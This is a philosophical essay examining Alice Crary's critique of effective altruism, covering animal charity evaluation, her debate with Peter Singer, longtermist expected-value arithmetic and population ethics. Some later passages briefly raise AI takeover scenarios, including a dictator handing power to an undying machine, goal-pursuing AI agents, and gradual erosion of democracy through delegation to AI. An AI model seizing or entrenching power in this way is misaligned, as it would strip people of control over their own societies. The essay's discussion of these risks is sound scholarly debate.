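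Crary agrees up to a point, but she argues in her composite critique that new metrics won't help someone who cannot recognise values. On this view, a humiliation index would not help a person who did not know what humiliation was. To understand a strike or a prison, she argues, we have to understand what the people in it are doing, and we cannot describe that in neutral terms. A detached evaluator therefore can't describe social life properly, let alone judge attempts to change it.

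Crary finds support in feminist, anti-racist and anti-colonial writers who protest against "false universals". A society may appear to its elites to honour equality or freedom, and they mistake their own view for a neutral one. She says that to understand such a society justly, we have to begin by appreciating what marginalised people suffer. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have no standpoint, since they won't look for the ways their standpoint distorts what they see. But these universals are false because they leave people out, and someone who objects to that is asking for everyone to count.

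Chappell replies to the institutional critique by arguing that EA's principles recommend working for systemic change if the critics' total evidence suggests it would do more good than the safer options, and that otherwise the critics have no grounds for preferring it. He would accept the record of civil rights activism as evidence for funding similar activism today. Crary and her co-editors write that EA's metrics cannot capture long-standing structural injustice. Chappell objects that they never explain why, and that effective altruists already make rough estimates of things as hard to measure as the value of preventing human extinction.

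Crary could say that the evidence favours systemic change but that only engaged people can appreciate it. That would answer Chappell if effective altruists refused to listen to such people, but on his principles they should listen, because he counts any reason for belief as evidence. Crary also suggests that it may be a mistake to judge political movements by their causal effects at all, since politics is unpredictable. It is unpredictable, but activists who have to choose between a boycott and a lawsuit can't avoid trying to predict what each would achieve.

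### Nine animal charities

Crary's test case is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities on EA's principles. Nine organisations received its highest or second-highest rating for 2019, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. The evaluator justified this focus by saying that people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, yet donors give only a small share of their money to farm animals. Six of the eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The other two, the Good Food Institute and the Brazilian vegetarian society, aimed more at changing the system. Crary says such ratings neglect groups such as vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of American cities, which work through churches and local markets.

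Welfare reforms might be the best use of the money, so the count alone does not show a bias. The evaluator's explanation is more damaging. According to Crary, its website said it was more confident in its assessments of the short-term effects of welfare reform than in those of the long-term effects of systemic change. But an effective altruist should consider the size of the expected benefit as well as the confidence of the estimate, and a small chance of ending factory farming might be worth more than a certain improvement in cages. Chappell makes the general point that if a bias towards measurable results does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has to correct for it.

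That supports the institutional critique. The composite critique fits the case less well, because people who could not recognise attempts at structural change would be unlikely to have rated two organisations that attempt it highly. Crary also admits that welfare reforms might hasten the end of industrial farming, though she thinks they might equally prolong it. Which they will do is a question about consequences, and no one can answer it just by being sensitive to animals' suffering.

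Evidence about EA's effect on animal charities is thin. One person who replied to Bruers had worked for animal groups inside and outside EA, and thought EA had greatly increased total funding. They also suspected that the early focus on corporate campaigns had led groups to neglect community building, which now made it harder to get volunteers. Chappell, in his review of the 2023 book, complains that its contributors list the harms to activists who lost grants without seriously comparing them with the gains to others.

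### What local people know

The activists make a simpler point that doesn't depend on any theory of value. Two contributors to the book, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, explain that campaigns for meat substitutes are unlikely to change what people eat in low-income communities of colour in the United States or outside the cities in Brazil, because the products cost too much and the shops that sell them are too far away. The *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* calls this a familiar insight of standpoint epistemology, the study of how people's social position affects what they can know. Effective altruists can easily accept it, since these campaigns do no good if people can't buy the food.

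The reviewer distinguishes this from a stronger claim that some contributors suggest, that members of a community know so well what will work there that outside evidence is less necessary. The reviewer finds this implausible because even the people harmed by social problems have trouble identifying the causes. In the debate, Singer gave the example of a trial in which researchers give bed nets to a random half of a group of villages and compare the numbers of children who die of malaria. A mother in one of those villages knows far more than the researchers about life there, but she sees too few deaths to tell whether the nets have reduced them by a fifth.

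Singer also recalled the PlayPump, a roundabout that was supposed to pump water while children played on it. The children got bored, and the women who fetched the water had to push it round, which was harder than using an ordinary pump. Singer rightly took this to show the value of testing, but the women could probably have predicted the problem if somebody had asked them.

Crary's own claim differs from both of these because it concerns what is wrong as well as what works. She told Singer about women who campaign against laws that take away their family's property when they are divorced or widowed. Such a woman may recognise an injustice that officials regard as mere custom, and a survey of household income might miss it. This is a good reason to listen to people before deciding what to measure. The reviewer notes that effective altruists spend a lot on finding out how to maximise QALYs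 and much less on asking people what they want, although GiveDirectly avoids the problem by letting recipients spend the money as they like. But once she has explained the injustice, an outsider can understand it and ask which campaign is most likely to end it.

The outsider might never have thought of her campaign. An effective altruist who compares expected benefits must start from a list of possible actions, and the reviewer points out that people with similar outlooks tend to produce similar lists. Liberation movements have thought about very different ways of organising society, and some have tried them in small communities. The reviewer thinks effective altruists should study the results.

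### The debate with Singer

Trained sensibilities hardly came up when Crary debated Singer in July 2024. In her written opening statement, *Open to Debate*, Crary (2024) listed four concerns: that randomised trials do not guarantee success in real life, that effective altruists neglect justice movements, that they reinforce the status quo with little accountability, and that many of them have turned to longtermism. Someone who thought moral value could be seen from a detached standpoint could share all four concerns.

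The philosophical critique persisted mainly as a complaint about evidence. Crary called randomised trials something like a gold standard, but said that effective altruists define evidence too narrowly, modelling it on the natural sciences. Singer answered that trials are not the only kind of evidence, and that he expected effective altruists to support groups trying to transform farming in the Global South if those groups could show some prospect of success. Crary found much of this reasonable but denied that it described EA as it had actually been. When Singer welcomed the idea of a broader effective altruism, she replied that his version "is not Effective Altruism anymore".

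Crary and Singer also disagreed about the facts. Crary said food companies often failed to keep their pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens, but Singer recalled a recent study in which over 90 per cent of such animal welfare pledges had been kept.

Chappell (2024), in *'Open to Debate' Singer/Crary EA debate*, called Crary "intellectually incurious" and accused her of offering a false choice, in which EA either ignores everything except randomised trials or isn't distinctive. Chappell, a committed defender of EA, overstates the first option, since Crary had spoken of trials "or similar". But she did ask what remained distinctive about EA once organisations such as GiveWell had adapted their methods. Singer answered that no organisation had rated charities by their impact before GiveWell. Crary replied that public health officials and development experts had been doing the relevant work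 all along.

Chappell had asked her whether she worried that her campaign might lead people to give less effectively. She said she could not quite answer, because the question presupposed a notion of effectiveness that she rejected, and she turned to the example of the women and the property laws. It is a good example, but it doesn't answer his question. If her criticism persuades someone to stop buying bed nets, more children may die of malaria, however we define effectiveness.

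Crary has continued to address the subject. In March 2026 she spoke at the Oxford Union for the motion "Modern philanthropy is reputation laundering", and her publication list from that June includes a forthcoming article called "Objectivity's Politics". None of the recent titles indicates a reply to Chappell, Berkey, or Sebo and Singer. Her latest article on EA, published in the journal *Philosophy* in early 2026, is about longtermism and AI.

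## Whether the charge undermines longtermism and the priority of AI risk

The article began as Crary's October 2025 lecture in Dublin, *If you're not outraged about AI, you're not paying attention*. She argued that longtermists help AI companies by repeating that human-level AI is probably close and that trying to build it is the most important and perhaps the most dangerous thing humanity can do. In her view, these claims hide the injustice and environmental damage the companies are already responsible for.

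Her objection to the moral theory behind longtermism is older. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary takes longtermists to reason roughly as follows:

1. From the point of view of the universe, we can recognise well-being wherever and whenever it occurs, so we can compare the well-being of people alive today with that of people in the distant future.
2. Each extra person whose life goes well makes the world better.
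3. If humanity survives, trillions more people may live well.
4. Even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction therefore does more good than almost anything else.
5. AI with the wrong values and engineered pathogens are likelier than climate change to cause extinction, so they should come first.

Crary denies that anyone can recognise well-being from such a standpoint, and thinks the rest of the reasoning collapses without it.

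### Harms in another century

Suppose an engineer is choosing a site for nuclear waste. The cheaper site would probably leak in 200 years and make some children ill, so she rejects it. She has compared a saving now with illness in the 2220s. To do that, she has to know how bad illness is for a child, which she can learn from children alive today, and to think that the date makes no difference. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Hilary Greaves, MacAskill and Elliott Thornley generalize the point about dates, arguing that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. This is equal counting applied to time, and the engineer can accept it without claiming any detached knowledge of value.

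Crary needs comparisons of this kind herself. She ends her article by calling for "a just and livable future", and she complains that Ord and MacAskill play down climate change. Much of the harm from this year's emissions will fall on people not yet born, so anyone who wants deep cuts must think that sparing those people is worth what we must give up now. Crary would say that environmental movements understand such harms through the history of who has suffered them, not by adding up well-being. That may well be so, but these movements still conclude that we should give something up today for people who will live later.

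### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future, meaning everything after about a century from now. The working paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, which also includes work by critics of the view.

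The working paper begins with a benchmark. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill then look for spending that does more good than this in the far future. Most effects of what we do fade or become unpredictable, so they look for conditions that would last for a very long time once the world had settled into them. Extinction is the obvious example. Their estimates of the lives saved per $100 depend on how many people they expect to live in the future:

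| Expected future people | Finding more asteroids | Preventing pandemics | Making AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

For AI, they assume that the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence for these figures.

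Crary's charge has some force against the larger estimates. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with a comparable moral status, including digital ones, and some of their largest projections depend on digital minds spread across the galaxy. The engineer could ask sick children how they felt, but nobody has met a digital person, and Nagel's remark about how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach suggests that even a complete description of one might not tell us whether its life was going well.

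The restricted estimate avoids this problem because it assumes ten billion people a century living on Earth for a million years, with no digital minds or space settlement. On that estimate, further work on asteroids or pandemics does less good than malaria nets, while work on AI does 4,000 times as much good as the nets. For anyone who distrusts forecasts of digital minds and space settlement, the longtermist case therefore rests mainly on AI, where the evidence is weakest.

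### Neutrality about creating people

All these figures assume that extra people make the world better. Yet when a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, few people would say that they have made the world worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. As Crary puts it, what matters is the quality of people's lives and not how many people there are. If the intuition is right, extinction would be terrible for those it killed, but the absence of later generations would not be a further loss.

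Neutrality about creating people faces an objection. Suppose a woman is taking a drug that would damage the hearing of a child conceived now. If she waits three months, as her doctor advises, she will have a different child, with normal hearing. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two options must be equally good, yet it seems better to wait. A defender of neutrality can answer that "neutral" does not mean "exactly as good". Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music may still be unable to rank them after the law firm offers another £100 a year. Similarly, having either child could be neutral compared with having none, even if having the second is better than having the first.

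The opposing view also has difficulties. If we simply add up well-being, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion, and Crary uses it to argue against longtermists in her April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

Crary does not want to defend neutrality either. She thinks there is no coherent abstract question of whether creating more happy people is a moral gain, and that philosophers who struggle with it suffer from "self-inflicted injuries". She says their puzzles don't arise for people who reject the calculating method.

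But a version of the puzzle does arise for the couple. They have to decide whether to wait, although conceiving now would deprive no child of better hearing, and they can think about this without imagining the point of view of the universe. Crary could reply that their answer depends on what good parents would do and gives us no formula for ranking populations. She may be right about the formula, but we can still ask whether she thinks it would be bad if everybody freely and painlessly stopped having children. An empty planet would contain no injustice, and nobody on it would suffer from the climate. Yet someone who hopes for a just and livable future presumably wants people to be there to enjoy it, though it doesn't follow that a trillion people would be a hundred times better than ten billion.

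### What a trillion people add

Suppose a measure would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. If only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today count, the measure saves 820,000 expected lives. If a trillion more people will live provided that we survive, and they count too, it saves another 100 million expected lives. Saving a life with malaria nets costs $4,000. At that rate, the measure is worth spending up to about $3.3 billion on if only living people count, and about $400 billion if future people do too.

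More than 99 per cent of the benefit in this example depends on rejecting neutrality about creating people, not on whether anyone can see value from nowhere. A person with a trained sensibility who thought it good to create more happy people would accept the larger figure, while a detached observer who was neutral about creating people would accept only the smaller one.

On Greaves and MacAskill's own assumptions about AI, if the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive and only those people count, $1 billion spent on reducing the risk saves 82,000 expected lives, whereas the same money spent on nets saves 250,000. But the 82,000 figure assumes a 0.1 per cent risk, which they chose to be very cautious. They also cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 per cent, at which the $1 billion saves 4.1 million expected lives, about sixteen times as many as the nets. So someone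 who accepts neutrality could still put AI first, depending on how likely the catastrophe is. The timing also matters, because most of today's adults would already be dead if the catastrophe came in 2100.

Another part of the longtermist case is compatible with neutrality about adding people. Greaves and MacAskill worry about a dictator who uses AI to take over the world and then hands power to a machine that has the same aims and never dies. Such a regime might rule over as many people as a free society would have contained. Southan (2022), summarizing a paper by Andreas Mogensen, explains that the longtermist case can rest on improving the lives of a future population of roughly fixed size, without assuming that adding people is good.

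### AI and climate change

The numbers also explain why Crary finds longtermists callous. If only living people count, a disaster that is certain to kill half of them, after which the survivors recover, is fifty times worse than a 1 per cent chance of extinction (4.1 billion deaths against 82 million expected deaths). If a trillion future people also count, the risk of extinction is an expected loss of about 10 billion lives, which makes it more than twice as bad as the disaster. Ord writes that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented global calamity but not an existential catastrophe, a distinction that matters enormously on this reasoning.

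Crary fears that such reasoning could justify almost any means, including killing millions of people in the near term. She grants that some longtermists actively oppose violence but says that their theory offers few safeguards. Greaves and MacAskill do offer one, since their main comparison covers only benefits that people can secure without net harm in the near future, and they do not assume consequentialism. This limits what their argument recommends, but it doesn't explain why killing people for the sake of the future would be wrong. To explain that, they would need a reason like the one Nagel gives for not twisting the child's arm.

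Crary also questions the ranking on its own terms. Ord argues that environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, by making politics less stable, than directly. Crary does not see why this should make it less urgent, and she is right, because a death caused by war counts as much as any other in an expected-value calculation. A better reason for putting AI first is neglect. In 2021, according to Greaves and MacAskill, only one major foundation made the risks of superintelligent AI a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. That is a reason to give the next pound to AI safety, though it weakens as funding grows, and it need not imply that climate change matters less.

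Crary also complains that Ord and MacAskill consider only remedies that fit within the present economic system, such as clean energy and international agreements. MacAskill does say that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but she dismisses this as empty rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective charities. Other longtermists, such as Schmidt and Barrett (2023) in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that we should give significant weight to institutions' very long-term effects when evaluating them, and suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Crary would answer, as in her composite critique, that a detached evaluator can't understand the institutions.

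### Singer and Setiya

Singer and the philosopher Kieran Setiya reject much of the longtermist programme without relying on Crary's account of moral knowledge. Singer, who still recommends the point of view of the universe, doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment. In a 2021 article that Crary quotes, he argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future if this moment is uniquely important, and worth doing even if it isn't.

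This is sensible advice for someone who has no idea how to influence the far future. Greaves and MacAskill would find it too convenient. Discussing malaria nets, they say it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the best way to help people now were also the best way to help people in a million years. But Singer needs only the weaker claim that nobody has shown another project to be much better, and the guesswork in Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate gives him some support.

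Crary thinks Singer concedes too much by proposing a future-oriented version of EA, since she believes EA cannot understand injustice in any century. She prefers *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), Setiya's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, in which he doubts the arithmetic and objects to what it leaves out. She takes the phrase "moral math" from the review, but complains that Setiya treats longtermism as a mere set of ideas and overlooks the money and power behind it. City Journal quotes his view that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". This is a claim about whom morality is for, and if he is right, digital people should not be counted, however well anyone understands their lives. He isn't denying that there are moral facts, since he adds that we cannot simply decide what is morally true.

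Setiya also disputes MacAskill's best guess that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming, citing a period of extreme heat about 251 million years ago in which more than 90 per cent of species died out. Climate scientists can investigate this disagreement without settling questions about the nature of value. If Setiya is right, climate change could itself end humanity, and a consistent longtermist would have to give it higher priority.

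### People already alive

Much of the argument about AI no longer mentions distant generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Crary places at the extreme end of those who fear AI, wants AI research halted because he expects it to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 with advisers nominated by 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN, discusses loss of control over AI alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, without calculations about trillions of future people. When the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that August, it mentioned sustainable development and the digital divide, both concerns of people living now.

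Governments can therefore take AI risk seriously without accepting longtermism, but that doesn't settle how much they should spend on it. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post by an effective altruist, argues that an AI takeover may be only ten or twenty years away, but that making AI safety a very high priority probably still requires some concern for future people. *A case against strong longtermism* reports a similar argument by Eli Lifland, that reducing existential risk is not much more effective than the best near-term charities if we ignore later generations. It adds that strong longtermism is distinctive because it makes even very small reductions in risk worth a lot of money. Both are consistent with the sums above, in which living people alone justify spending billions and including the future trillion raises the figure to hundreds of billions.

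Crary has a different reason for rejecting the priority of AI risk. In her April 2026 talk, she doubts that language models will become "agentic", because she takes agency to involve stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it. Models already carry out long tasks as agents, whether or not they can do this. A system also need not question its goals to be dangerous, and one that pursued them without question might be more dangerous.

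She also says that longtermism gives AI companies an excuse to race ahead and ignore the harm they do. Some executives may use it that way, and she quotes Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." But longtermist calculations support caution at least as much as speed. If a trillion lives depend on avoiding a catastrophe, it would be worth delaying the technology for years to make the catastrophe slightly less likely. Longtermism also doesn't excuse a company for exploiting its workers, since treating them properly need not make extinction more likely.

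### Whose futures are counted

Crary's recent work devotes more space to the history of longtermism than to its logic. *The Dangers of Effective Altruism*, a December 2025 interview with her on the podcast OVERSHOOT, presents longtermism as older than EA and rooted in Silicon Valley transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people overcome ageing and other human limits. In the April talk she traces longtermism to Nick Bostrom, who joined a transhumanist email list as a graduate student. In 2002 he coined the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006, three years before Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can.

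An idea can have odd origins and still be correct, but origins matter more when longtermists choose which possible futures to consider. An expected value calculation needs a list of possible futures as well as possible actions, and the *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* objects that the futures longtermists discuss most come from a few prominent or loud voices, or from science fiction. There is no reason to think these are an even sample of what might happen, and the reviewer adds that nobody has a good account of what an even sample would be.

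This version of the charge is more damaging than Crary's because it applies even if longtermists recognise value correctly. Greaves and MacAskill base their population estimates on six scenarios, in which civilisation stays on Earth, fills the solar system or fills the Milky Way, with or without digital minds. The scenarios differ in how many people there are, but not in how those people live together. The biggest scenario dominates the sum. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected people, which makes everything that might happen on Earth negligible by comparison. The size of the largest future considered therefore largely determines the result. Díaz Alva (2026) makes a related complaint in *Between Two Clocks*, that longtermists picture the future as abstract, uniform time. Treating time as uniform is harmless if it means only that people matter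 equally whenever they live, but it is a poor guide to what might happen at different times.

The reviewer's remedy is to consult novelists, artists and liberation movements, which may lead longtermists to projects they have tended to dismiss. As the reviewer points out, longtermists are willing to spend money to slightly raise a very small chance of an excellent future, and revolutionaries propose the same thing. A longtermist can reply that revolutions often go badly, but can't reject one merely because it will probably fail.

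Greaves and MacAskill describe a machine that seizes power and a dictator who entrenches it. In her talk, Crary describes a different future, in which officials, teachers and doctors gradually leave their decisions to AI, lose the skills they no longer use, and have fewer occasions to meet people who disagree with them. There is less and less room for democratic life, even though nobody seizes power. This future might also last for a very long time, and longtermists could estimate its probability as well as they can estimate the others.
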